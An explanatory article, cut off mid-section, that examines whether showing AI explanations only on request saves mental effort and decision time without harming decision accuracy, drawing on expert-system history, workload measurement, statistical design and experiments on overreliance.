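# On-demand explanations of AI advice: effects on mental effort, decision time and accuracy

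## What the claim says and which designs it compares

AI systems now advise people on many decisions that people still make themselves, such as whether to grant a loan or what a medical scan shows. Often the system can also explain its advice. Designers can show the explanation with every case or only when the person asks for it. A common argument for showing it only on request is that this saves mental effort and time without making the final decisions less accurate.

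A loan officer is reviewing an application that an AI system has rated "high risk". In one version of the software, a panel beside every rating lists the reasons for it. For this application, they are two missed payments last year, a short time in the current job and a lot of debt for the income. In the second version, the officer sees the same rating but has to press a "why?" button to open the panel. An officer who doesn't press the button decides from the application and the rating.

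The rating is the AI advice, meaning the system's recommendation or prediction for the case. The panel is the explanation, meaning added information about why the system gave that advice. It could instead show a few similar past loans or a written rationale. Because the officer makes the final decision, the relevant measure is the accuracy of the officer's decisions made with the AI's help, also called team performance.

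Team performance can suffer from overreliance, which is following wrong advice, or underreliance, which is rejecting correct advice. To observe both, a study must include cases where the AI is wrong. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), participants judged loan requests, some with correct AI predictions and some with wrong ones, across six scenarios that varied the help they got from the AI and its explanations.

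The two errors combine by simple arithmetic if every case ends in a yes or a no, because rejecting wrong advice then means deciding correctly. Let *p* be the share of cases on which the AI is right, *u* the rate at which the officer rejects right advice, and *o* the rate at which the officer follows wrong advice. Then

team accuracy = *p*(1 − *u*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *o*).

An invented example shows why this is worth writing down. Suppose the AI rates 80 of 100 loans correctly. With the permanent panel, the officer rejects 4 of the 80 correct ratings and follows 14 of the 20 incorrect ones, which leaves 82 correct decisions. With the button, the officer rejects 8 correct ratings and follows 10 incorrect ones, which also leaves 82 correct decisions. Accuracy is the same, but the officer is warier of correct and incorrect ratings alike. With an AI this accurate, overreliance must fall by four percentage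 points to offset each one-point rise in underreliance.

### The designs

The permanent panel and the button are two of four ways to handle an explanation when the advice itself is always visible.

| Design | What the officer sees first | What makes the explanation appear |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | The rating | Nothing: there is none to open |
| Always-on explanation | The rating and the panel | It comes with every rating |
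| On-demand explanation | The rating and a "why?" button | The officer's request |
| Adaptive explanation | The rating, with the panel on some cases | A rule in the software, such as "show when confidence is low" |

On-demand and adaptive explanations both put less on the screen, but in an adaptive design a software rule controls when an explanation appears. This spares the officer the choice, but the rule can hide an explanation the officer would have wanted or show one the officer would never have opened. *Less or More* (2025), a study of AI recommendations on very small devices, compared no explanation, always-on explanations and adaptive ones. Because software controlled the display in the adaptive condition, those results are at best indirect evidence about explanations that officers open themselves.

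The effect of on-demand explanations depends heavily on the request rate, which is the share of decisions on which the user opens the explanation. A user who never opens it gets the no-explanation design plus an unused button, while one who always opens it gets the always-on design plus an extra click.

On-demand advice is easy to confuse with on-demand explanations because both involve a button. With on-demand advice, the AI's rating and any explanation stay hidden until the officer asks, whereas an officer with on-demand explanations has already seen a rating such as "high risk" before deciding whether to request an explanation. An officer with on-demand advice can therefore judge a loan before seeing the rating, and may never see it for some loans. If accuracy rises or falls under this design, the cause may be the missing rating, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of explanations.

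### Three claims in one

If the argument for on-demand explanations is right, people will experience a lower cognitive load, reach their final answers sooner, and be no less accurate. Any one of these predictions can fail while the other two hold. Cognitive load is the mental effort a task demands, which researchers usually measure by asking people to rate it.

Mental effort might not fall, because the button replaces some reading with a small extra decision on every application about whether to ask for an explanation. An officer who finds the panel easy to ignore could find the button more tiring.

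The time saving is also less certain than it looks, because it depends on how much of the always-on explanation people were reading. Suppose, again with invented figures, that reading the panel takes ten seconds, pressing the button takes one, and the officer spends one second per case deciding whether to press it. An officer who reads every always-on panel spends ten seconds a case on explanations. With the button, the officer spends 1 + 11*r* seconds, where *r* is the request rate, so the button saves time if the officer opens fewer than about 82% of the panels. But people skim, and if the same officer reads only one always-on panel in three and spends no time on the rest, the average drops to 3.3 seconds and the button saves time only at request rates below about 21%.

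Accuracy could suffer if the officer doesn't ask for an explanation in the cases where the panel would have exposed a mistake. Mental effort and decision time could then both fall while the bank makes worse loans.

The claim requires only that on-demand explanations make accuracy no worse, so it would still be true if accuracy did not change. It would arguably also hold if accuracy fell by an amount too small to matter, provided that researchers set that threshold in advance. Higher accuracy would not make up for a failure to save effort or time, since saving them is the whole reason for hiding the explanation panel.

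The claim compares on-demand explanations with always-on ones. Testing it requires two groups of officers who get the same advice and the same explanation, and differ only in how the explanation is displayed. Comparing officers who have a rating and a button with officers who have no AI mostly measures the value of the rating. Comparing them with officers who get only a rating measures the effect of making an explanation available. Both comparisons are reasonable, but neither shows what happens when a bank moves a permanent panel behind a button.

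Treating these outcomes separately is an old idea. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a review of the explainable AI literature, summarises Dhaliwal and Benbasat's 1996 framework for evaluating systems that explain themselves. Its measures include satisfaction, confidence, trust, decision efficiency and accuracy. Much of the later advice about when to show explanations draws on the first three.

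### Explanations on request in expert systems

The "why?" button descends directly from a command in MYCIN, a 1970s program that advised physicians on infections. MYCIN was an expert system, meaning it reasoned from if-then rules acquired from specialists. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a retrospective chapter by MYCIN's developers, traces its explanation facility to a debugging aid. Edward Shortliffe, one of the developers, had added a RULE command that displayed the rule the program was working on, written in the programming language LISP. The team realised that showing physicians the same rule in English would partly justify the questions the program asked them. Randall Davis then turned RULE into WHY and added another command, HOW.

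*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces a consultation in which a physician uses these commands. When MYCIN asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, the physician types WHY. The program replies that the answer will help determine the category of the organism, lists three properties it has already established, and prints the rule it is trying to apply: if the infection did not come from the hospital, there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8 on MYCIN's scale of certainty) that the organism belongs to the enterobacteria. Typing WHY again moves one step up the chain of reasoning, to the reason the program needs the category. Typing HOW with the number of a statement moves down, to the evidence for that statement. These commands mostly explained why the program needed a piece of information. The physician could type questions about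 the finished advice in free text at the end.

According to *Explanation as a primary task in problem solving*, WHY and HOW became the foundation of nearly all the explanation facilities built by the time it was written. MYCIN printed some intermediate conclusions unprompted, but its developers write that they more often thought of explanations as answers to specific requests. They also surveyed 200 physicians, who ranked high-quality explanation first among the requirements for an acceptable consultation program. Explanation on request was therefore close to the default from the start. It arose from a debugging command and a typed interface, and the developers mention no trial comparing it with a permanent display.

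*Explanations from Intelligent Systems* (Gregor and Benbasat, 1999) reviewed the existing research in *MIS Quarterly*. Part of its theory concerns the cognitive effort of both getting an explanation and reading it. Gregor and Benbasat concluded that people will not use explanations that take "too much" effort to reach. They advised providing explanations automatically where this is fairly unobtrusive, or else through hypertext links. A hypertext link is an on-demand explanation that takes very little effort to request, so they accepted both automatic and on-demand designs and objected mainly to the effort required.

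They also found that explanations matter to users when something looks anomalous, when users want to learn, or when they lack a specific piece of knowledge. The first case is encouraging for the "why?" button, since a strange rating is a good reason to press it. But it is also where the accuracy part of the claim is most open to doubt, because a wrong rating that looks ordinary gives the officer no reason to ask.

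### Why preferences do not settle it

More recent design reviews have been more favorable to explanations on request. In *How to explain AI systems to end users*, Laato and colleagues (2022) drew 16 design recommendations from 25 empirical studies. The only one about timing is to provide explanations on demand rather than all the time. Five of the studies support it, on the grounds that constant display can hurt the user experience and even make a system harder to understand. Laato and colleagues treat it as one of two steps that apply to practically every system. The five main goals they identify in the studies are understandability, trustworthiness, transparency, controllability and fairness, not the speed or accuracy of decisions.

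One of the five supporting studies is a survey. Chazette and Schneider (2020), in *Explainability as a non-functional requirement*, questioned 107 people in Brazil and Germany, most of them confident with technology, about explanations in everyday software. Asked when explanations should appear, 71 respondents (66%) said only on demand, 30 (28%) said only when something exceptional happens, four wanted both and two wanted none. As Chazette and Schneider describe it, the question offered explanations on request, in exceptional situations, or both. It did not offer an explanation with every output, so we cannot tell from the survey how many people would have chosen that.

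The same respondents disagreed about whether explanations save time. When Chazette and Schneider sorted their free-text remarks, 12 described explanations as a way to work or decide faster and 16 described them as time-consuming. Both groups may be right about the software they use. Measuring how long tasks take would be more useful here than a larger survey.

Haque, Islam and Mikalef (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) from a user perspective*, reached a more mixed conclusion from 58 user studies. In most cases an explanation appeared automatically with the decision, and users wanted it short, with supplementary information available on request. This is a layered design that combines always-on and on-demand explanations, so the finding does not support showing explanations only on request. The two teams also treat the Chazette and Schneider survey differently. Haque and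 colleagues classify it under explanations that come with the recommendation, while Laato's team cites it in favour of explanations on demand.

People seem to like asking an AI about its predictions. Weitz, Zellner and André (2022), in *What Do End-Users Really Want?*, showed 92 people in the United States mock-ups of a phone app that detects stress. In one version, users could ask the app questions about its prediction. In the second, they could change the inputs and see the result. The third showed which features influenced the prediction, and users could click for details. About 57% preferred asking the app, compared with 24% for the feature display and 20% for changing the inputs, but satisfaction with the explanations did not differ significantly between the three. All three versions were interactive, so the survey did not compare explanations on request with a fixed display. The mock-ups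 also had no working AI model behind them.

Participants in the study by Weitz and colleagues also said they would be willing to spend more time on an explanation if they could ask questions or interact with it. That may be a good reason to build such an app, but it gives little reason to expect quicker decisions. It also shows how someone can sincerely prefer explanations on request even if the claim is wrong about time.

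Preferences are still worth knowing because they suggest whether people would tolerate a design, and complaints about clutter are a fair hint that a permanent display has drawbacks. But they provide almost no evidence about accuracy. An officer who approves a bad loan because they didn't press the "why?" button will probably remember a quick, uncluttered decision, and would say so in a survey.

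## How effort, time and unharmed accuracy are measured

Mental effort is the hardest of the three outcomes in the claim to measure. Nobody can observe it directly, so researchers mostly rely on ratings.

### Ratings of mental effort

The usual questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, which NASA researchers created for aviation. In *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)*, Hart and Staveland had people rate ten possible sources of workload in 16 experiments, ranging from simple mental tasks to aircraft simulations. The finished questionnaire has six scales, which the table shows with invented answers for a loan officer.

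| Scale | What the respondent rates | Rating (0–100) | Weight (0–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | How much thinking, deciding, remembering and searching the task took | 70 | 5 |
| Physical demand | How much bodily activity it took | 5 | 0 |
| Temporal demand | How much time pressure they felt | 40 | 3 |
| Performance | How well they think they did, from good (0) to poor (100) | 30 | 2 |
| Effort | How hard they had to work to perform as they did | 60 | 4 |
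| Frustration | How insecure, irritated or stressed they felt | 35 | 1 |

The weights come from a second step in NASA's manual. The officer sees all 15 pairs of scales and picks the scale in each pair that contributed more to the workload. A scale's weight is the number of times the officer picks it, so the six weights add up to 15. The weighted score is the sum of each rating times its weight, divided by 15, which here gives 805/15, or about 54. The raw score is the average of the six ratings, 240/6 = 40. It is lower partly because physical demand, which hardly matters at a desk, counts as much as mental demand.

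*Investigating the Task Load* (2025) notes that many researchers skip the NASA-TLX weights to save time. Hart (2006), in *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later*, looked at 29 studies that compared raw and weighted scores and found that the raw score was sometimes more sensitive, sometimes less and sometimes equally so. A study comparing an explanation button with a permanent panel can use either score, as long as it uses the same one for both groups.

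The performance scale is more worrying. It measures how well people believe they did, so a design that makes officers feel successful lowers their "load" score even if they think just as hard. Reporting the scales separately would reveal this. Hart considers being able to examine the scales separately a strength of the questionnaire, but Babaei, Dingler and colleagues (2025), in *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?*, object to studies that use the mental demand scale in place of the total. Their review of 75 papers from the main conference on human-computer interaction (HCI) found 22 different terms for what the questionnaire measured, and only 16 of the papers specified whether the score was raw or weighted.

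Babaei and colleagues also doubt that the questionnaire picks up real differences in difficulty. They analysed data from 98 people who typed with a single key while groups of letters lit up in turn, every second for some participants and every half-second for the others. Participants needed 11.8 steps per character in the fast version and 5.6 in the slow one, but their average load scores, 48 and 52, did not differ significantly. The fast version may not have been much harder, though, because its steps were half as long and a character took just under six seconds in both versions. Hart is probably right that when load scores don't differ, it is almost impossible to tell whether the questionnaire missed a difference or there was none.

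Education researchers often use a single question instead. Respondents rate their mental effort on a task from 1 ("very, very low") to 9 ("very, very high"). The question is quick enough to repeat after every decision, but it doesn't identify the source of the effort.

Cognitive load theory, which also comes from education research, divides load by its source. Schmeck, Opfermann and colleagues (2014), in *Measuring cognitive load with subjective rating scales during problem solving*, describe three kinds:

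- **Intrinsic load** comes from the complexity of the task, which depends on how many things a person must consider together and what they already know.
- **Extraneous load** comes from poor presentation, such as a chart on a different page from the text about it.
- **Germane load** comes from the thinking that produces learning, although some theorists now prefer to call this a use of mental resources and not a load.

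A "why?" button leaves the loan application as complex as before, so its designers hope to reduce extraneous load. But the button could also reduce germane load, if officers stop thinking about the AI's reasons. A lower total score wouldn't show which kind of load had fallen. Ahn and Alikhani (2025), in *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, asked about each kind of load with one question worded for AI explanations. But their 698 respondents were judging explanations in written scenarios, not making decisions with an AI's help.

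Some newer questions cover only the effort of using the AI. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) averages three items on how demanding the AI was to understand, how difficult it was to know when to rely on it, and how much effort it took to spot the important information. Such items should be better than the NASA-TLX at detecting the effort added by a cluttered panel. They would not capture effort that shifts to other parts of the task, such as when an officer skips the explanation and has to study the application more closely.

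"Saving effort" is also somewhat ambiguous. Babaei and colleagues describe a framework by Xie and Salvendy that treats workload as a curve over time. The curve's highest point is the peak load, the area under it is the accumulated load, and the accumulated load divided by the time taken is the average load. If the button makes a day's work shorter but no easier from minute to minute, accumulated load falls but average load doesn't. Ratings reflect some unknown mixture of the three.

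### What one rating for many decisions leaves out

Experimenters often collect a single effort rating after a whole block of decisions. In *Timing and Frequency of Mental Effort Measurement*, van Gog, Kirschner and colleagues (2012) tested whether this gives the same result as rating each task. They gave 87 secondary school students three easy and three hard puzzles about days of the week. Students who rated every puzzle on the nine-point scale averaged 3.75, while those who gave one rating at the end averaged 5.23, close to the first group's average of 5.47 for the hard puzzles alone. In a second experiment, 39 students did both, and their final rating (4.87) was again higher than the average of their six separate ratings (3.99).

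Schmeck and colleagues found the same pattern in university students' ratings of effort and difficulty, but no such gap in their ratings of interest and motivation. The harder puzzles seemed to predict the final rating best, so people apparently remember the difficult parts when they give it.

A single effort rating at the end of a block could hide the saving that on-demand explanations are supposed to bring. Suppose the button makes 35 routine loans slightly easier and leaves five difficult ones as they were. If the officer's rating mostly reflects the difficult five, it will hardly change. A block rating also can't show whether the officer found it tiring to decide whether to press the button, or whether effort rose on the loans where they opened the panel.

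Asking about effort after every decision solves much of this but constantly interrupts people. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), a study of AI-assisted writing, used adapted NASA-TLX questions after each task. Over 40 short loan decisions, most people would probably tolerate at most one effort question per loan.

### Measuring effort without asking

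Researchers can also infer effort from behavior or physiological signals. In a secondary-task experiment, the officer might judge loans while pressing a key whenever a tone sounds. Slower responses to the tone suggest that judging the loans is taking more of the officer's attention. Schmeck and colleagues note that this method tracks load continuously, but it complicates the experiment and can disturb the main task.

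Pupils widen when people think harder, so an eye tracker can track effort during a single decision. But pupils also respond to light, and opening a bright panel changes the light reaching the eye. An experiment on hidden explanations would have to keep screen brightness the same in both designs.

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. When mental demand rises, slow theta waves over the front of the head usually strengthen and faster alpha waves further back weaken. Zhang, Ketenci Argin and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring the Effect of Mental Workload and Explanations on Appropriate AI Reliance*, combined the two into a workload index. Their equation divides theta by alpha, so higher values mean more effort, although a sentence in the paper describes the ratio the other way round.

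The study recruited 45 people to identify objects in noisy pictures and kept the data of the 34 who had answered nearly all the questions. Each participant saw 240 pictures, each with four possible answers. They had six seconds to choose alone, then saw the AI's answer and had another six seconds to make a final choice. In one of the two sessions, the AI's answer also came with a heatmap showing which parts of the picture had influenced it. The AI was right on 80% of the pictures.

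A clustering program used the EEG data to sort each person's first decisions into low and high workload. For pictures the researchers had classed in advance as easy or hard, the sorting matched their classes 79% of the time, which suggests that the index tracks difficulty.

Participants overrelied on the AI more on high-workload pictures, where their odds of resisting wrong advice were about a tenth of those on low-workload pictures (odds ratio 0.10, 95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.21). People with the AI were more accurate than either people or the AI alone on low-workload pictures, but less accurate than the AI alone on high-workload ones.

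The heatmaps had no significant effect on accuracy at either workload level. Zhang and colleagues also report no effect on reliance, but they give identical figures for the heatmaps' effect on two different reliance measures. One set is probably a copying error, so the accuracy results are safer to use.

People are worst at spotting wrong advice on the cases they find hard, which is the experiment's main lesson for the claim about on-demand explanations. The experiment doesn't show whether explanations add to mental effort, because the researchers measured workload before the AI's answer appeared. It also can't show any effect on speed, because the six-second windows were fixed.

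### Decision time

The clock should start when the case appears and stop when the person submits a final answer, so that it includes the time spent deciding whether to ask for an explanation, pressing the button, waiting for the panel and reading it. Starting the clock later, for instance when the person begins entering an answer, would leave out much of the time that on-demand explanations are supposed to change. Questions about effort should be asked outside the timed period.

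Decision times are nearly always skewed, because they can't fall below zero but a difficult case or a phone call can stretch one decision to several minutes. If five loan decisions take 20, 22, 25, 28 and 205 seconds, the mean is 60 seconds, although four of the five took less than half that. Researchers therefore often compare medians or average the logarithms of the times. Using logarithms reduces the influence of extreme values and lets researchers express the difference between two designs as a ratio, such as "10% faster".

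These methods need care here because a button produces two kinds of decision, those made with the explanation open and those made without it. Suppose an officer with a permanent explanation panel takes 35 seconds on every loan. With the button, the officer takes 30 seconds on eight loans out of ten and 70 seconds on the two where they open the explanation. The median falls from 35 to 30 seconds, an apparent saving, but the mean rises from 35 to 38, so the officer finishes the day's loans later. An average based on logarithms is 35.5, almost no change. A bank that pays for the officer's hours should care about the mean, however awkward statistically, and a good study would report it beside the median.

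Speed also means little without accuracy, since anyone can decide faster by thinking less. For example, a loan officer could save time by approving every loan the AI rates "low risk" without reading the application.

### The Evaluative AI experiment

One experiment measured effort, time and accuracy together and included a comparison close to the one needed to test the claim. Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, tested a proposal that an AI should give evidence for and against each option without recommending one. In the experiment, 375 participants in Germany judged four people each, using 20 personal characteristics, such as age and education, to estimate the probability that each person's income was above the median. More accurate estimates earned a bonus of up to £6.

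Kornowicz randomly assigned participants to five groups. Participants filled in the NASA-TLX once, after all four tasks. Kornowicz measured time from the start of each task to the submitted estimate, and accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for above the median, 0 for below). Lower scores are better. An estimate of 80% scores 0.04 if the income is above the median and 0.64 if it is below. Always answering 50% would score 0.25.

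| Group | What participants saw | Mean time (seconds) | Mean load (0–1) | Mean Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | No AI help | 41.3 | 0.264 | 0.200 |
| Recommendation Only | The AI's probability | 41.2 | 0.275 | 0.173 |
| Evidence Only | All the evidence, always displayed | 56.4 | 0.292 | 0.185 |
| Recommendation and Evidence | The AI's probability and all the evidence | 57.2 | 0.270 | 0.201 |
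| Evaluative AI | The evidence behind two buttons | 51.7 | 0.280 | 0.230 |

The three groups with access to evidence were significantly slower than the two without it, but reported load did not differ significantly between any of the groups. Kornowicz suggests that the extra time was too short to feel demanding, since there were only four tasks and the fastest and slowest groups differed by about 16 seconds. The single questionnaire at the end may also have been too insensitive to detect a small difference. Either way, decision time alone would not have been a reliable measure of effort in this study.

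The most relevant groups are Evidence Only, which always had the evidence on screen, and Evaluative AI, which had the same evidence behind buttons. The Evaluative AI group was 4.7 seconds faster per task, but the difference was not significant. A rough 95% interval, calculated from the published averages and spreads, runs from 13 seconds faster to 4 seconds slower. Kornowicz had predicted that the group with buttons would be the slowest, because they also had to choose whether to look. The buttons could reduce decision time only to a limited extent, because 57 of the 91 people who had them opened the evidence in every round.

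Neither group saw a recommendation, so the comparison tests on-demand evidence for people deciding without AI advice. The results could differ for an officer who has already seen a "high risk" rating.

### Showing that accuracy is no worse

Kornowicz found no significant difference in Brier scores between the five groups (*p* = 0.154). This means only that the data cannot rule out a difference of zero. They may not rule out a large difference either, especially if the study is small, so the result does not show that hiding the evidence did no harm.

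The button group had the worst average score, 0.045 worse than the group with permanent evidence, with a rough 95% interval of 0.01 to 0.08 worse. For comparison, the AI itself scored 0.178 on these individuals, only about 0.07 better than someone who always answers 50%. The gap between the two groups is weak evidence that the buttons caused harm, because picking out one pair of groups after seeing the results tends to exaggerate differences. But it would be a mistake to cite the experiment as showing that accuracy was unharmed.

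A non-inferiority test checks whether any loss of accuracy from on-demand explanations is smaller than a chosen margin. Researchers set this margin, the largest loss they would accept, before collecting any data. Suppose it is three percentage points. The test starts from the assumption that on-demand explanations reduce accuracy by at least that much. In practice, researchers calculate a 90% confidence interval for the change in accuracy and reject the assumption if the interval's lower end is above −3. This gives a 5% chance of wrongly accepting a design that is exactly three points worse.

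With a three-point margin, an interval from −2 to +2 points for the change in accuracy would pass, but one from −6 to +4 would fail, even though an ordinary significance test would report "no difference". An interval from −2.5 to −0.5 would also pass, although the new design is then almost certainly a little less accurate. Whether that is acceptable depends on the margin. Three points allows up to three more wrong decisions in every 100 loans, and a bank and a cancer clinic might reasonably disagree about whether saving a few seconds per case justifies that risk.

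Non-inferiority tests need a lot of data. Suppose accuracy is really 80% in both arms of the experiment, and the researchers want an 80% chance of passing the test (its power). With a margin *d* and an accuracy *p*, the number of independent decisions needed in each arm is

*n* = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 2*p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

The number 1.645 comes from the one-sided 5% error rate and 0.842 from the 80% power. With *p* = 0.80 and *d* = 0.03, *n* is about 2,200. Because the margin is squared, a one-point margin would require nine times as many decisions, almost 20,000 per arm. If on-demand explanations actually lower accuracy by one point, the three-point test would need about 5,000 decisions per arm to have the same power.

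Decisions by the same person are not independent, because careful people tend to be right more often than careless ones. The intraclass correlation is the share of the variation in correctness that comes from differences between people. If it is 0.05 and each person makes 40 decisions, the required number of decisions grows by a factor of 1 + 39 × 0.05 = 2.95. Each arm then needs about 6,500 decisions, or about 163 people, compared with 55 people if the decisions were independent.

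Having each person make more decisions does little to reduce the number of people needed. With 80 decisions each, an arm would still need about 136 people, and it would need at least about 110 however many decisions each person made. The two relevant groups in Kornowicz's experiment had 64 and 91 people making four estimates each. That was probably too few to show that accuracy was unharmed, which the experiment was not designed to do.

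### Why requests distort comparisons

In an experiment with a "why?" button, people choose when to open the explanation, and they are likely to do so more often for hard cases. Comparing the decisions where they opened it with those where they didn't can therefore be badly misleading.

In a hypothetical set of 100 loans, 70 are easy and 30 are hard. Officers judge 90% of the easy loans correctly with or without an explanation. On the hard loans, an explanation raises their accuracy from 60% to 65%. If they open explanations for 20 hard loans and 10 easy ones, they will judge about 73% of those loans correctly, compared with 86% of the rest. The explanations therefore appear to lower accuracy by about 12 points, even though they improved it on hard loans and had no effect on easy ones.

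The same distortion affects time and effort. Decisions in which people request an explanation take longer, partly because they read it and partly because the case was already difficult. Adjusting statistically for difficulty can remove some of this distortion, but an officer may ask because something about an application seems odd, and no variable in the data captures that. People who ask often may also differ from people who rarely ask, such as in how careful they are.

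The sound comparison is between all the decisions of officers randomly assigned the button, including those where they ignored it, and all the decisions of officers assigned the permanent panel. In Kornowicz's experiment, dropping the 34 people who didn't open the evidence every time would have meant comparing a self-selected group of keen readers with everyone in the other condition. Medical researchers likewise analyse patients by the treatment they were assigned, whether or not they took it.

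Comparing whole conditions can't show whether reading an explanation helps the officers who ask for one. An experimenter could test this by choosing at random, after an officer presses the button, whether the explanation appears. The decisions made with and without an explanation would then all follow a request, so they should be about equally hard.

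## What always-on explanations add and what they cost

A bank that moves explanations behind a button will lose little accuracy if permanent explanations barely improve decisions, and it will save little time if officers barely read them. Few experiments compare a button with a permanent panel, but many compare permanent explanations with none, and these give a fair idea of how much accuracy the bank could lose and how much time it could save.

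### The average gain in accuracy

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, did a meta-analysis of 33 studies of explainable AI (XAI) from 27 articles, averaging their results and giving more weight to the more precise studies. In all the studies, people made decisions with a right and a wrong answer, and Haag compared how often they were right.

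Meta-analyses usually report standardised differences: the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation (spread) of individual scores. If loan officers' accuracy has a standard deviation of ten percentage points, a standardised difference of 0.1 is one percentage point. A standard deviation of ten points is about what chance alone would produce if each officer made 20 decisions and had a 75% chance of getting each one right.

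| Comparison | Standardised difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Explained advice against no AI help | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Explained against unexplained advice, all studies | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| – studies with low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| – studies with some concerns | 0.11 | −0.04 to 0.25 |
| – studies with high risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |
| – all except those with high risk | 0.07 | −0.01 to 0.15 |

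An officer with a "why?" button sees the AI's advice whether or not they press it, so the relevant comparison is between advice with and without explanations. Among 7,706 participants, explanations added about 0.9 percentage points of accuracy (interval 0.1 to 1.6), assuming a ten-point spread in scores. Explained advice had a far larger gain over no AI help, so most of the benefit seems to come from the advice itself.

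The true gain from explanations may be even smaller than 0.9 points. Haag rated each study's risk of bias with a standard checklist for randomised trials, looking for problems such as unclear random assignment or researchers dropping participants afterwards. The four studies with the worst ratings reported the largest benefits. Without them, the estimate falls to 0.07 and is no longer statistically significant. (The "some concerns" row contains an error, since Haag reports a significant *p*-value of 0.02 beside an interval that includes zero. The low-risk and high-risk rows show the pattern without it.)

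Some experiments had better results than this average. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024), for example, reported that explanations helped people perform better. Haag also found that five unusual comparisons out of 68 accounted for most of the variation between studies, and that removing them left the average almost unchanged, at 0.10. The type of explanation made no clear difference. Lists of influential features had an effect of 0.11, similar past cases 0.07, and counterfactuals, which describe what would have to change for the AI to give different advice, −0.02.

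This is fairly good news for on-demand explanations. An officer who never presses the button gets unexplained advice, so the average loss should be around one percentage point, and officers who sometimes press it should lose less. This assumes that having the button doesn't change how people treat the advice, which comparing explained with unexplained advice can't test. Large effects in opposite directions could also average out to nearly zero.

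### Explanations that make wrong advice more convincing

In a study by Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), 257 medical students made 3,855 diagnostic decisions. Explanations made the students more accurate when the algorithm was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Opposing effects like these partly cancel out when averaged over a set of cases, and the net effect depends on how often the AI errs.

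In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) studied explanations written by a large language model (LLM). Their 320 participants each made 20 predictions about either whether a person earned more than a certain amount or whether a student passed a course. Everyone saw a prediction from OpenAI's GPT-4o. One group saw only the prediction, while three others also saw an explanation written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

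The four groups did not differ significantly in accuracy, but people who saw neutral explanations followed the AI significantly more often than people who saw only its predictions. Marusich and colleagues separated the cases by whether the AI was right and found that much of the extra agreement was with wrong predictions. They had not planned that analysis in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the main result, but it would explain why following a fairly accurate AI more often did not make people more accurate.

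Participants' response times are less useful for the claim about on-demand explanations. The text appeared word by word, and timing began only when all of it was on the screen, so the times leave out most of the reading time. Even so, people with the extremely persuasive explanations were by far the slowest.

Another experiment took place in a health competition run by MIT Solve, a programme that funds social ventures and has to reject about half of its applications before its judges see them. For *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (2025), Lane, Boussioux and colleagues had 228 evaluators, 72 of them experts, screen 48 applications. OpenAI's GPT-4 recommended passing 20 and failing 28. Each evaluator worked under two of three conditions: without AI, with recommendations alone, or with recommendations and written rationales.

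Evaluators without AI made the same decision as GPT-4 in 54% of cases. Agreement rose to 73% with recommendations alone and 75% with recommendations and rationales. The two-point difference came from applications the AI recommended rejecting, where agreement was about 60% without a rationale and 65% with one. When it recommended passing an application, agreement was 88% either way. Rationales had the most influence where the grounds for rejection were subjective, such as whether an application was good enough to be worth a reviewer's time. Evaluators followed those recommendations 12 percentage points more often when they came with a rationale.

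Following the AI more often did not lead to better choices. In a later paper on the same experiment, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), Lane, Boussioux and colleagues report that evaluators in both AI conditions outperformed those without AI, but those given rationales did no better than those given only recommendations. They also found signs that rationales led evaluators to reject more of the promising but unconventional ideas.

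In a newer version of the research, as quoted in *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026), bare recommendations improved decisions but explained ones did not. Rationales also "substantially" increased the number of rejected ideas that an independent expert panel would have advanced. The versions therefore differ on whether people with rationales did better than people with no AI. Both support the conclusion that rationales were no better than bare recommendations, so the lack of added benefit is more certain than the harm.

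The rationales might also have taken time, but the experiment could hardly have detected it because a countdown gave evaluators two and a half minutes per application. Decision times did not differ between conditions. GPT-4's rationales were around 200 words long, which takes most people about 50 seconds to read, so anyone who read one in full had noticeably less time for the application itself. This may partly explain the main result, since the researchers concluded that people were relying on persuasive text when they would otherwise have checked for themselves.

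Showing explanations only on request might have helped in both of these experiments, because people would have read fewer persuasive explanations. But an evaluator who rightly suspects that a recommendation is wrong has a good reason to request an explanation, and a fluent one could persuade them to drop the suspicion.

Both experiments used models that are now well out of date. Newer models make fewer mistakes for people to catch, but they may give more convincing explanations for their remaining wrong answers.

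### When an explanation makes errors easy to spot

Explanations can also reduce overreliance. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that the effect depends on how much work it takes to check the AI. A person can do the task alone, check the AI's advice, or accept it. Accepting takes almost no effort but sometimes leads to a wrong answer. People weigh the effort of each option against its benefits, so an explanation changes their behavior only if it makes checking much easier.

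On this account, many earlier experiments found no benefit because reading the explanation took about as much work as doing the task. In one type of experiment, for example, people answered questions about a passage, and the explanation was more text. Someone willing to read the explanation carefully could have read the passage instead.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the idea with mazes, in five experiments with 731 people in total. Each maze had four possible exits, and the participant had to find the real one. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. In the explanation condition, the AI also highlighted its route. When the AI was wrong, the highlighted route went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could see the mistake.

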